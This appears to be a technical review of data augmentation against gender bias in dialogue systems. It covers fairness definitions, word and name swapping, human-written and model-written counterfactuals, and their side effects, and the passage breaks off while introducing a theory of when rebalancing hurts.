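# Data augmentation against gender bias in dialogue systems, and its side effects on fairness

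## How dialogue systems learn gender bias and what counts as fair

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, such as the chit-chat models researchers built around 2019 or today's AI assistants. These systems learn from text that people wrote, so they also learn the writers' habits of speaking about men and women. A system shows gender bias when its replies vary with gender in a way they should not, for instance when a message about a woman gets a ruder reply than the same message about a man. One common remedy, data augmentation, changes the training text. Its best-known form, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), adds copies of the training dialogues with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. Related methods collect new dialogues, or discard some, until men and women appear equally often. Judging these remedies requires some understanding of how bias gets into a model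 and a definition of fairness.

### From messages to replies

Early chit-chat models learn from pairs of messages and human replies. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of model on about 2.5 million such pairs from Twitter. Their generative model reads the message word by word, condenses it into a list of numbers, and then writes a reply one word at a time. For each position in the reply, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. Training makes the words of the human reply more probable by lowering the sum of −log p(wₜ | C, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where C is the message and w₁, w₂, … are the words of the human reply. Their retrieval model returns whichever of its 500,000 stored utterances best matches the message.

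Neither procedure distinguishes grammatical rules from prejudice. If people reply more harshly to messages about women, a model that does the same predicts their replies better. Liu and colleagues give an example from the retrieval model. When the message was about a man's cute laugh and smile, the model replied that he was the sweetest. When "she" replaced "he", it replied that she was cute "but she is also kinda evil".

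Most dialogue models since then have been fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset after their initial training. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) took a model that had learned to continue Reddit discussion threads from some 2.2 billion examples and fine-tuned it on LIGHT, a far smaller collection of dialogues set in a text-based fantasy adventure game. Assistants go through more stages. According to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a model at OpenAI first learns to predict the next word of a large body of text, then trains on examples of how to follow instructions, and then undergoes reinforcement learning, which steers it towards responses that people prefer or that meet set criteria. Bias can enter, shrink or change at each of these stages, so correcting one dataset affects only part of what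 the model has learned.

### Where the bias sits in the data

The plainest imbalance is in how often men and women appear at all. LIGHT is the work of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They invented characters, wrote a short self-description (a persona) for each, and then played the characters in conversation. Of the 1,877 characters, most have no stated gender, but 258 are male and 159 female. Dinan and colleagues also ran a list of gendered words ("king", "she", "father") over six dialogue datasets and worked out what share of the gendered words was male:

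| Dataset | Gendered words among all words | Male words among gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 0.94% | 73.4% |
| Reddit | 1.32% | 69.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.08% | 65.9% |
| Daily Dialog | 1.02% | 59.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.07% | 53.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.28% | 50.1% |

The balance of male and female words varies widely across the datasets, and it is almost exactly even in ConvAI2, where people chat as ordinary personas. But the counts depend on the word list, which lacks "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT, so they miss some of the least flattering references to women.

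Even if a text mentioned men and women equally often, it could still describe them differently. In LIGHT's personas, references to men outnumber references to women by 1,238 to 439, partly because many of the women are presented as somebody's wife or daughter. For example, Farmer Bob's wife likes to look after the animals and helps Farmer Bob every day. Three annotators checked the personas for offensive content, and just over 2% were flagged by at least one of them. They flagged none of the stereotyped female personas that Dinan and colleagues print as examples, so a filter for offensive language would have missed these too. A similar pattern appears outside fantasy games. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) lists the words most over-represented in Wikipedia biographies of each gender, including the verbs "presiding" and "oversee" for men and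 "kisses" and "cooking" for women.

Gender bias also appears in what people say *to* men and women. In one LIGHT dialogue, a merchant sets up a stall in a room that a wife is trying to clean, and tells her that they should both do their jobs. The 2020 paper distinguishes three dimensions: speaking about someone, speaking to someone and speaking as someone. The distinction matters for remedies that swap words, because changing "he" to "she" in a message usually changes the gender of the person being discussed, while the gender of the person typing remains unknown.

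### Amplification

Dinan and colleagues found that a model trained on LIGHT amplified the gender imbalance in its data. They sorted the test dialogues by the gendered words in the human reply. Replies with only male words made up 27.2% of the test set, and replies with only female words made up 7.6%. In the female-only group, the human replies contained no male words, but nearly 78% of the gendered words the model produced were male. In one of these dialogues, a character had just introduced herself as Abigail, and the model answered, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

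The human reply is only one of many acceptable ones, so a male word in the model's reply need not be a mistake. But 78% is higher than even the 73.4% for LIGHT as a whole, although people had written only about women in these conversations. The way a model turns probabilities into text probably explains part of this. Dinan and colleagues note that generative models tend towards generic replies, and theirs searched for the most probable wording. If "king" has a probability of 60% in some context and "queen" 40%, a program that always picks the most likely word will write "king" every time, which exaggerates the imbalance in the data.

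Before this effect was found in dialogue systems, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) reported that models trained on a gender-biased corpus amplify the bias. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect in OLMo 7B, a modern language model whose training text is all public. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and found only 28 occupations that occurred more often with female words than with male ones. They then generated over three million texts about the same occupations. Women were slightly rarer in the output of the base model (before any fine-tuning) than in the training data. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions mentioned women more often, but the stereotypes about which jobs women do remained.

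The newest evidence suggests that a model's behaviour is hard to predict from word counts in its training data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked versions of OLMo 3 from each training stage for stories about workers of unstated gender. The instruction data, about 2.1 million examples, contains 7.7% more female words than male ones, but its mentions of most of the 15 occupations tested lean male. After training on this data, the odds that the model made its character a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model, and after the final stage they were 3.14 times those of the base model. Neither the small surplus of female words nor the male lean in occupations explains an increase of that size. Carpenters and mechanics stayed overwhelmingly male throughout. The study covers only one model family at one size, so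 its findings may not generalise, but they give reason to doubt that equal counts in the data will produce equal behaviour in the model, as a good deal of augmentation work assumes.

### Two notions of fairness

Liu and colleagues put fairness into an equation. They collect messages that mention a man or a woman and give each one a counterpart that is identical except for its gendered words. Call the two halves of such a swapped pair C_A (male) and C_B (female). A dialogue model is fair, by their definition, when

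E M(D(C_A)) = E M(D(C_B))

Here D is the dialogue model, which turns a message into a reply. M is a measurement that turns the reply into a number, for instance 1 if a classifier judges the reply offensive and 0 if not. E is the average over all messages of that kind. The formula means that replies to the male halves and replies to the female halves get the same average score, which this report calls equal treatment under swapping. Liu and colleagues measured offensiveness, positive and negative sentiment, the variety of the wording, and the number of words related to careers or family. Their generative model gave offensive replies to 36.8% of the male messages and 40.1% of the female ones. The relative gap is the male score minus the female score, divided by the male score. Here it is −9.1%, which is negative because the female score is higher.

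The equation is easy to test but quite permissive. It concerns averages, so a model may treat the two halves of many pairs very differently as long as the differences cancel out. A model passes if it insults everybody at the same rate, or if it answers every message with "I don't know". Passing on one measurement also doesn't imply passing on the others. Liu and colleagues describe their result as dialogue systems being less friendly to women, but this test can't establish that, since most of the words they swapped refer to the person under discussion rather than the user.

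Equal correctness is a different demand: the system should make mistakes about people of different genders equally often. Sicilia and Alikhani (2023), in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, apply it to a game in which one player asks questions to work out which object in a picture the other player has in mind. Pictures with men outnumber pictures with women two to one in the game's dataset, and ordinary models carry a preference for male pronouns into their questions. A mistake here is a failure to mention the person's gender where the context calls for it, or a mention where it is wrong. (Both notions are special cases of a broader condition that Sicilia and Alikhani call score parity.)

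A system can satisfy equal treatment under swapping but have unequal error rates, or the reverse. Suppose the message "Ask me something about the woman in the picture" has a swapped counterpart with "man", and a system answers both with "Is he wearing a hat?" The replies are identical, so they get the same scores for tone, politeness and variety, and equal treatment holds perfectly. But the pronoun is right for every man and wrong for every woman, so the error rates are unequal. Now suppose another system always gets the pronoun right but adds a sneer whenever the person is a woman. Its error rates are equal, at zero, but it fails equal treatment on any sensible measure of politeness.

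Sicilia and Alikhani draw on a known result about classifiers, that requiring the same output for every group makes no sense when the task is to predict the group. A speaker who has to choose between "he" and "she" is predicting a group. Requiring equal correctness for every group is also flawed, because a system that misgenders half of all men and half of all women meets that requirement.

### Which differences are legitimate

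The choice between the two notions depends on whether every difference in replies is a bias, which is disputed. Liu and colleagues object to Dinan and colleagues' method of counting gendered words because it "confuses gender bias with reasonable differences between genders". A reply about a queen, for example, ought to contain "she". In a later paper, *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues try to distinguish reasonable differences from bias. They treat "actress" in a reply about a woman as a reasonable gender feature, but "jealous" as a biased one if the same message about a man gets a compliment. They warn that augmentation could push a model towards the same reply for everyone, and so towards sentences like "he gave birth to a baby".

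In practice, they separate reasonable gender differences from unreasonable ones with tools not much subtler than the word counting they criticise. To collect examples of unbiased language, they discard every utterance that is offensive or strongly emotional, or that contains a career or family word. This would also remove a neutral remark about a woman's office job. I think most readers would agree that the objection to counting words is sound, but nobody in this exchange has an automatic way to tell a reasonable difference from an unreasonable one.

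Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, take the opposite starting point and define bias as any measurable difference in the distribution of words or topics. They study how models react to first names. The strict definition is easier to defend there because a name has no necessary connection with a person's job or hobbies, so if sandwiches come up more often after a woman's name, that counts as bias. But they add in a footnote that some users may want a system to acknowledge their identity and may feel erased if it does not. Ideally, they write, users could choose. Eloundou and colleagues describe a similar conflict for assistants that remember a user's name. Names are an unreliable guide to gender, which is a reason to ignore them, but some personalisation might serve a user better. To address this, they measure separately whether one group gets worse responses, whether differences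 reinforce harmful stereotypes, and whether there are differences of any other kind.

Most tests of language models have taken the strict view of fairness. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and classed 32 of them as rewarding identical treatment of groups. Identical treatment is sometimes wrong. The military draft in the United States, for example, applies only to men. When Wang, Phan and colleagues added instructions to be unbiased, models that had correctly named women as over-represented in an occupation switched to answering that neither gender was. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models can recognise such differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership mattered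 to a question before answering it. This method recognised legitimate differences best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Both papers rely on multiple-choice questions that mix gender with race, religion and other attributes, so they cannot settle how a chatbot should talk about women, but they do give reason to doubt that a smaller difference in treatment is always an improvement.

### What counts as a side effect

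A side effect of augmentation is an unintended change in fairness or other behaviour. The gap may shrink for offensive replies but widen for positive ones. It may also reverse, which is known as over-correction, or shrink for gender while the model treats another group worse. Replies may become duller or less accurate for everyone, and checking for equal treatment under swapping will not reveal this if both halves of the pairs are equally affected. Because extra training alone can change a model's behaviour, attributing any of these changes to augmentation requires a comparison with the same model trained in the same way on unaltered data.

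The relative gap also needs careful interpretation because it can grow while the absolute gap shrinks. If the rate of offensive replies falls from 10% to 1.0% for men and from 11% to 1.2% for women, the relative gap doubles from −10% to −20%, even though both groups get far fewer offensive replies and the absolute gap falls from 1 percentage point to 0.2.

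## How training dialogues are swapped, rewritten and rebalanced

Two ways of changing a set of dialogues can both produce equal counts of men and women but teach a model different things. Researchers developed the earliest method, swapping gendered words, for tasks much simpler than conversation.

### From pronouns to conversations

Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because she is late", a program should link "she" to "the doctor". In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested three such programs, which linked pronouns to occupations more accurately when the sentence fitted the gender stereotype. The difference averaged 21.1 points of F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false links. Zhao and colleagues then swapped the gendered words in a copy of the training text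 and trained on the original and the copy together, as described in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019). Combined with a correction to the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model), this removed the difference on their test sentences.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave counterfactual data augmentation its name and a definition. Let D be a set of training examples (x, y), where x is a text and y the correct answer, and let c be the operation that swaps gendered words. The augmented set is

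D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

Swapping the gendered words leaves the answer y the same, because the doctor's gender should not affect which words refer to the doctor. The original and swapped examples together link "he" and "she" to doctors equally often, so favoring one pronoun does not improve a model's predictions in training. Lu and colleagues found that in one coreference model, the average difference between the scores for "he" and "she" fell by 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03, while accuracy barely changed (67.4 against 67.2). They also found that on the original data, the bias grew as the model's errors shrank.

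Conversation needs a different definition because the "answer" is a reply, which can also contain gendered words. If the message is "The queen looks tired" and the reply is "She needs a holiday", swapping only the message would teach the model to call a king "she". Dinan and colleagues copy every dialogue that contains a word from their gendered list and swap the listed words throughout the copy, so the new example is (c(x), c(y)). Liu and colleagues tested the same idea under the name "counterpart" data augmentation.

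A model trained to give the same reply to both versions of a gender-swapped prompt learns to ignore gender. If the reply is swapped too, the model learns that people say the same things about men and women, apart from the gendered words. Swapping replies preserves reasonable differences, but it also keeps every insult in the data and applies it to both genders.

### What each procedure does to the counts

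An invented example shows how the procedures differ. Of 100 dialogues about doctors, 80 call the doctor "he" and 20 call the doctor "she". People remark on the doctor's looks in 8 of the "he" dialogues and 10 of the "she" dialogues.

| Procedure | "He" dialogues | "She" dialogues | Remarks on looks, "he" | Remarks on looks, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 8 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| Two-sided swapping | 100 | 100 | 18 (18%) | 18 (18%) |
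| One-sided swapping | 20 | 80 | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) |
| Random swapping | about 50 | about 50 | about 9 (18%) | about 9 (18%) |
| Downsampling | 20 | 20 | about 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |

Two-sided swapping keeps the originals and adds a swapped copy of each, while one-sided swapping deletes the originals. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a software package that offers both. Two-sided swapping is the default because, as the table shows, the one-sided version reverses the imbalance without reducing it. One-sided swapping makes most sense for fine-tuning a model that has already learned the original imbalance, and even then it is hard to know how much to apply.

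Two-sided swapping equalises what is said about men and women as well as how often they appear. Each gender ends up with all the remarks originally made about the 80 men and the 20 women. This equality comes partly from treating men worse, since remarks on looks rise from 10% to 18% for men as they fall from 50% to 18% for women.

The procedure also raises the gendered share of the training data, because dialogues without gendered words get no copy. If the 100 doctor dialogues sit among 900 that never mention gender, that share rises from 10% to 18% (200 of 1,100).

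Random swapping avoids duplicating text. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) swap each document with a probability of one half and keep only the result, so the amount of text stays the same. They worried that duplicated text has unnatural statistics, because almost every word occurs an even number of times and the vocabulary is too small for the length. This concern is reasonable, but they did not test it separately. With random swapping, the gender balance varies by chance. Among 100 dialogues, the number of "he" dialogues has a standard deviation of 5, so it will usually fall between 40 and 60. For a rare occupation with only ten dialogues, a split of 8 to 2 or worse occurs about one time in nine.

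Hall Maudslay and colleagues give each document a 50% chance of being swapped as a whole, to keep the text coherent. A single choice should likewise cover a whole dialogue and any persona attached to it, or a doctor in the conversation may change gender between one turn and the next.

Downsampling discards 60 of the "he" dialogues at random. This equalizes the counts but doesn't change what people say about each gender, so they still remark on women's looks five times as often as on men's. It also wastes data. In the test set of LIGHT, the fantasy-game dataset, male-only replies outnumber female-only ones by about 3.6 to 1. If the training data has similar proportions, balancing these two groups would discard 72% of the male-only replies. A variant keeps every dialogue and gives each "she" dialogue four times the weight, but the model then relies heavily on the same 20 conversations, including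 the 10 about looks.

The same arithmetic applies to any text with a gender imbalance, including the ranked pairs of responses that help to train assistants.

### A dialogue swapped by hand

The table above assumes that every swap works. Suppose a program has a short list of pairs (he/she, his/her, man/woman, father/mother, son/daughter) and has to swap a conversation between Laura and a friend. Laura's persona presents her as a mother of two. She tells the friend about her daughter's new surgeon, the friend asks a question, and Laura adds some details. These are the sentences that cause trouble:

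| Original | After swapping | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| I am Laura, a mother of two. | I am Laura, a father of two. | The name no longer fits the persona |
| I liked her, and her office is lovely. | I liked his, and his office is lovely. | The first "her" should become "him" |
| Did she train here herself? | Did he train here herself? | "Herself" is not on the list |
| She has a portrait of Elizabeth Blackwell, the first woman to earn a medical degree in the United States. | He has a portrait of Elizabeth Blackwell, the first man to earn a medical degree in the United States. | The sentence is now false |
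| Sam, the nurse, was kind. They explained everything. | Sam, the nurse, was kind. They explained everything. | Nothing changes, so Sam has no counterpart |

The English word "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". Lu and colleagues choose between them with a tagger that labels each word's part of speech, so a possessive "her" becomes "his" and an object "her" becomes "him". Word lists used without this step can easily produce errors. The sample list in the *FairLangProc* documentation pairs "his" with "hers", which would turn "his patient" into "hers patient". It also pairs "priest" with "nun", although a nun is not a female priest.

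These errors occur in real data. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) used the word list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues to swap gendered words in online biographies. In one woman's biography, "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The list also lacked "himself" and "herself", so a programmer whose name was changed from Laura to Anthony had still taught "herself" some Python. Dinan and colleagues mention both ungrammatical sentences and incomplete lists as reasons to involve people.

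When the swap list lacks a gendered word, augmentation can strengthen that word's associations as well as produce ungrammatical sentences. The list that Dinan and colleagues used lacks "wench", so a sentence with "wench" and no other gendered word is not copied. If the sentence does contain another gendered word, the copy keeps "wench", which strengthens the link between "wench" and the words around it.

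False statements are harder to avoid because they follow from the method itself. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Christina, who won the beauty contests Miss Ukraine-Earth and Miss Earth. Swapping words from a list turned her into a man called Joe who had won Miss Earth. Better systems changed the title to "Mr Earth", which reads well but is still untrue of Christina. Such errors may be tolerable in a chit-chat model, but they are more serious in an assistant that people consult for facts. Tokpo and Calders advise caution wherever facts matter.

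Swapping leaves out non-binary people because a list of pairs changes every "he" to "she" and every "she" to "he" but has no counterpart for singular "they". If none of the 100 doctors is non-binary before the swap, none is afterwards. If a few are, two-sided swapping makes them a smaller share of the data because it doesn't copy their dialogues. A researcher could add a third version of each dialogue with "they", but that also requires changing verbs ("she is" becomes "they are") and can make it unclear whether "they" refers to one person or several.

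Swapping gendered words is fairly easy in English. In many other languages, adjectives and other words must also change to agree in gender with the swapped noun. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a 2019 method by Zmigrod and colleagues that re-inflects whole sentences between masculine and feminine.

### Three ways to treat names

When swapping gendered words, Lu and colleagues leave a word unchanged if it refers to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth does not become King Elizabeth. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this can strengthen a bias. If a text about Tom includes the sentence "He is a successful and powerful executive", the augmented copy keeps "he", and the model is trained on the stereotype twice.

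In the doctor example, suppose 60 of the 80 male doctors and 10 of the 20 female doctors have names. Of the copies, 60 keep "he", 10 keep "she", 20 change from "he" to "she" and 10 change from "she" to "he". The originals and copies together include 150 dialogues with "he" and 50 with "she", so the share of men falls only from 80% to 75%.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap first names too. Using United States records of how many men and women have each name, an algorithm pairs 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, matching them as closely as possible in both frequency and how strongly they indicate gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair John with Taylor, a name many men also have, and the swap would often leave the gender unchanged. Matching only on the strength of the gender signal might pair a common name like James with a rare one like Sybil, which would then appear mostly in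 sentences originally written about James and become a new marker of male contexts. A separate program identifies when words like "Rose" and "Mark" are used as names.

They tested this on word embeddings, not dialogue. One test measures how much more closely male words are associated with mathematics, and female words with the arts, than the reverse, with 0 meaning no difference. For embeddings trained on newspaper text, the score was 1.32 without treatment, 0.67 after plain swapping and 1.16 with the exception for named people. The exception kept most of the bias, as they had predicted. With name swapping, the score was −0.49, an association in the opposite direction. Their significance test covers only the original direction, so it can't show whether this reversal was more than chance.

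Plain swapping did much less on Wikipedia text. It lowered the mathematics score only from 1.64 to 1.58, and the score on a similar test for science rose from 1.51 to 1.66. Name swapping lowered the mathematics score to 1.06. It was also the only approach that reduced indirect bias, which is association between words that are not themselves gendered. For example, "football" and "business" can be close together because both are associated with men.

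The third option is to replace names with neutral placeholders, as Zhao and colleagues did. Tokpo and Calders point out that real text still contains names, so they appear in the model's input, with their old associations, once people use it. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) compared swapping names with hiding them on a pronoun task, again outside dialogue, and found that swapping reduced bias more.

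The conflict between consistency and truth remains. Swapping names would turn Laura into a believable father, but it would also turn Elizabeth Blackwell into a man falsely credited with a first. A practical compromise might be to swap only the names of private and fictional characters, though any bias about public figures would remain. This suits conversations about invented personas better than news text. Smith and Williams took a related approach, scrambling the names in training conversations.

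### Dialogues that people rewrite or write

Dinan and colleagues paid annotators to make swaps that their word list could not. They began with the personas, because a persona shapes the whole conversation. For each gendered persona in LIGHT, an annotator wrote a counterpart of the opposite gender, changing only the genders, so a king gained a matching queen. Annotators also swapped the genders of other people in the description, so a daughter described by reference to her father became a son described by reference to his mother.

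Swapping genders balances the references but keeps the stereotypes. A wife who spends her days cooking for her husband becomes a husband who cooks for his wife, but the original wife remains in the data. Dinan and colleagues therefore also asked workers to create new characters, with strong and diverse descriptions free of stereotypes, and showed them examples such as a woman who is passionate about exploring the world. The workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones. Dinan and colleagues say that they excluded the male personas from this round, but their own counts show 120 new male characters. LIGHT ended up with 646 female characters and 608 male ones, up from 159 and 258.

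They then had workers act out 507 new dialogues with these personas, 6,658 utterances in all, or about 6% of the size of the original dataset. They chose more female characters than male ones and encouraged the workers to assume the genders were equal in this fantasy world.

Writing new dialogues can make remarks on looks less common for women without making them more common for men, which swapping cannot do. Suppose people write 60 new dialogues about female doctors and none mentions the doctor's looks. There are now 80 dialogues for each gender, and remarks on looks occur in 12.5% of those about women, down from 50%, while the rate for men is still 10%. But the new dialogues reflect the workers' instructions as well as their habits, and human writing is expensive. The LIGHT collection was small, and on its own it improved the model less than a combination of methods did.

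### Counterfactuals written by a model

A language model could swap gender as quickly as a word list, with grammar closer to a human's, but it has to be trained on pairs of texts that are identical except for gender. Tokpo and Calders describe in *FairFlow* how Qian and colleagues had people write such pairs and trained a model called the perturber on them. The perturber can change the gender of one chosen person and leave the others alone, so that a male commander becomes female and "his men" become "her men". The results in the rest of this section all come from classifiers of biographies and online comments and from fairly small general language models, not from dialogue systems.

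Tokpo and Calders wanted to do without the human examples. Their 2023 method makes its own pairs from the faulty output of a word list:

1. The word list, including name pairs, swaps the gendered words in a text.
2. ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words, flags those that look wrong in context, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy", and the program blanks them out.
3. BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, fills in the blanks.
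4. A classifier throws out texts whose gender has not changed.

A second copy of BART then learns to turn the original texts into the repaired ones. During training, a separate classifier, the discriminator, predicts the gender of the output, and the generator is penalized if that gender is the same as in the original.

The generator repaired many of the errors in the hand-swapped dialogue. The word list had produced "When she was just a kid, Mark had a strong passion for music", and the generator replaced "Mark" with "Helen". It also corrected "prides himself" to "prides herself". But it sometimes changed details unrelated to gender. In one biography it turned a bachelor's degree in nursing into a master's, and in another text it changed "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article". These errors are harder to catch than the word list's because they read fluently.

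FairFlow also removes the need for a hand-made word list. The user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier learns from it to find other gendered words, and a second network separates the part of each word's embedding that carries gender from the rest. FairFlow finds the word's counterpart by replacing that part with the average for the other gender. Many of the resulting pairs are sensible, but the list also matches "jesus" with "mary" and "human" with "female", which treats "human" as male. FairFlow then adds the name pairs of Hall Maudslay and colleagues to the list and applies the repair steps from 2023.

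Both papers measured the gender gap in a classifier trained on the augmented text, meaning the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises a true case, such as a biography of someone in a male-dominated job. Tokpo and Calders skewed the training data so that there would be a clear bias to remove.

| Training text | Biographies, 2023 | Comments, 2023 | Biographies, 2024 | Comments, 2024 |
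|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.105 | 0.940 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| Swapped by word list, with names | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Written by the model (in 2024, fully automatic FairFlow) | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

Both ways of swapping remove most of the gap. The model-written text has no clear advantage, since it matches the word list on biographies and does worse on comments. The best results in 2024 came from combining a hand-made list with the automatic repairs, which left gaps of 0.044 and 0.005. FairFlow also covered cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the unaltered data produced no gap. On those cases, the word list created a gap of 0.030 and the fully automatic version of FairFlow created a gap of 0.010. These gaps may be noise, because the test set had only about 1,000 cases, but they suggest that augmentation can also introduce a gap where there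 was none.

The model-written text does better on fluency. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a lower score means more fluent text. FairFlow's comments scored 64.0, compared with 76.4 for the word list and 69.7 for people's original comments. Text that is more fluent than people's own comments has a drawback as well as a benefit for training a chatbot, because its users will still make typing errors.

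### Whether poor counterfactuals do harm

Bad swaps seem likely to make bad training data, and a result in Tokpo and Calders's 2023 paper supports this. When they trained their generator on the uncorrected output of the word list and left out the discriminator, it changed the gender of only 51% of the texts, and the biography gap was 0.162, up from 0.105 without any augmentation.

The 2023 failure probably has more to do with missed swaps than with ungrammatical ones, so I don't think it shows that ungrammatical swaps are harmful. A classifier can learn from an ungrammatical sentence as long as the gender has changed. The word list itself, including "spinsters" and "mistresses", reduced the gap to 0.045. In the *FairFlow* paper, Tokpo and Calders trained BART on uncorrected swaps in what looks like the same set-up, and this time it changed the gender of 98.7% of the texts and left a gap of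 0.051.

Dialogue systems are different because they have to write. The BART model trained on uncorrected swaps reproduced their errors, and a chatbot trained on "Did he train here herself?" may well do the same. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) found with news text that swapping can also damage a model's general command of language. They attribute this to swapped sentences drifting too far from the text the model first learned from. They use a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. The program then samples several rewrites, groups those with the same meaning, and estimates how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning. It discards the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty and trains on the rest.

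The stereotype score in the next table is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a stereotyped completion above an anti-stereotyped one, so an unbiased model scores 50. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one.

| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 |
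| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT, context-aware | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, context-aware | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language ability by 11 points and changed its stereotype score by less than 2. The context-aware method recovered nearly all of the lost ability, but it was only slightly better at reducing bias, and on tasks such as classifying biographies it mostly did no better than plain swapping. The largest model treated had about a billion parameters, so the damage may be smaller in today's systems. The larger model that supplies the context may also add its own stereotypes. The filter offers little protection because it removes uncertain sentences, and stereotypes are often quite predictable.

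More natural text did not bring more fairness in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025). The study took 2,649 posts that mention a social group and replaced the group using four methods. Two used a large language model, which either received a list of group terms or chose its own. A third used a dictionary sorted by grammar, and the fourth tried every term and kept the versions to which GPT-2 assigned at least as high a probability as the original. The large language model produced the best Dutch, though with the list it once turned "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black", an idiom for discrediting a person) into a meaningless phrase about making someone white. The GPT-2 method often broke the rules of Dutch grammar.

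Bauer and colleagues conclude that the model-written counterfactuals did not improve fairness, particularly for toxic sentences, but their figures are more favourable. They measured how much the detector's output changed when only the group mentioned in a sentence changed, with 0 meaning no change. The average fell from 0.24 before augmentation to 0.13 and 0.16 with the model-written versions. The likelihood method, which produced ungrammatical sentences, did best at 0.10. However, it also produced 49,104 examples, more than twice as many as any other method, so the methods were not compared on quite equal terms.

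The average combines opposite results for harmless and hostile phrases, such as "hug" and "destroy" followed by the name of a group. The differences almost vanished for harmless phrases, but for hostile ones they grew under all four methods, from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. With gender terms alone, they rose from 0.10 to between 0.21 and 0.25. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic counterfactuals introduced noise, but the original detector had no extra training on unaltered posts, so part of the change may come from the additional training itself.

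## Theory of when rebalancing hurts, with its test in a guessing game

Downsampling discards dialogues the system could have learned from. Building on this concern, Sicilia and Alikhani argue mathematically that augmentation can leave a dialogue system less fair than training on the original, unbalanced data. Their argument depends on the kind of bias in the data. If people call women "he", a system that imitates them learns the same mistake. But if people refer to everyone correctly and only talk about men twice as often, every dialogue is a good example, and imitation may be enough.

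### A score for correct references

The running example is GuessWhat?!, the game about a secret object in a picture. The picture and the object form the context C, and the questions and answers form the dialogue D. The attribute A is 1 if the context involves a woman and 0 if it does not. A scoring function s gives each dialogue a number from 0 to 1. A collection of dialogues has score parity when

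E[s(D, 0) | A = 0] = E[s(D, 1) | A = 1]

Parity means that the average score is the same with and without the attribute. The parity gap Δ is the absolute difference between the two averages.

The choice of s determines what kind of fairness this is. If s is the output of a toxicity classifier, dialogues that involve women must be no more toxic on average than other dialogues, which is close to equal treatment under swapping. For equal correctness, Sicilia and Alikhani choose

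s(D, A) = |A − v(D)|

where v(D) is 1 if the dialogue contains a female word such as "she", "woman" or "girls", and 0 if it contains none. The score is 1 for either kind of mistake, a missing female word or an unwarranted one, and 0 otherwise, so the average score is an error rate.

The gap for women compares pictures that involve a woman with all other pictures, which may show a man, a dog or a bus. The gap for men must be calculated separately, with a list of male words. Separate calculations make it easy to extend the definition to more than two groups, but a system can have a small gap for men and a large one for women. The score is also rather crude, because a system that asks "Is she wearing a hat?" about a man gets full marks as long as the picture also involves a woman.

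### Why imitating fair dialogues works

The theory builds on an earlier framework for teaching machines to converse like people. Sicilia and Alikhani (2022), in *LEATHER*, proposed to judge a system by its test divergence. Take a context, a human dialogue D about it and the system's own dialogue D̂ about it, apply the same test h to both, and average the difference:

TD(θ) = E |h(D, A) − h(D̂, A)|

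Here θ stands for the system's parameters. The test can be anything that yields a number from 0 to 1, such as the variety of wording or a rating by a human judge. A low test divergence means the system resembles people in whatever respect the test measures.

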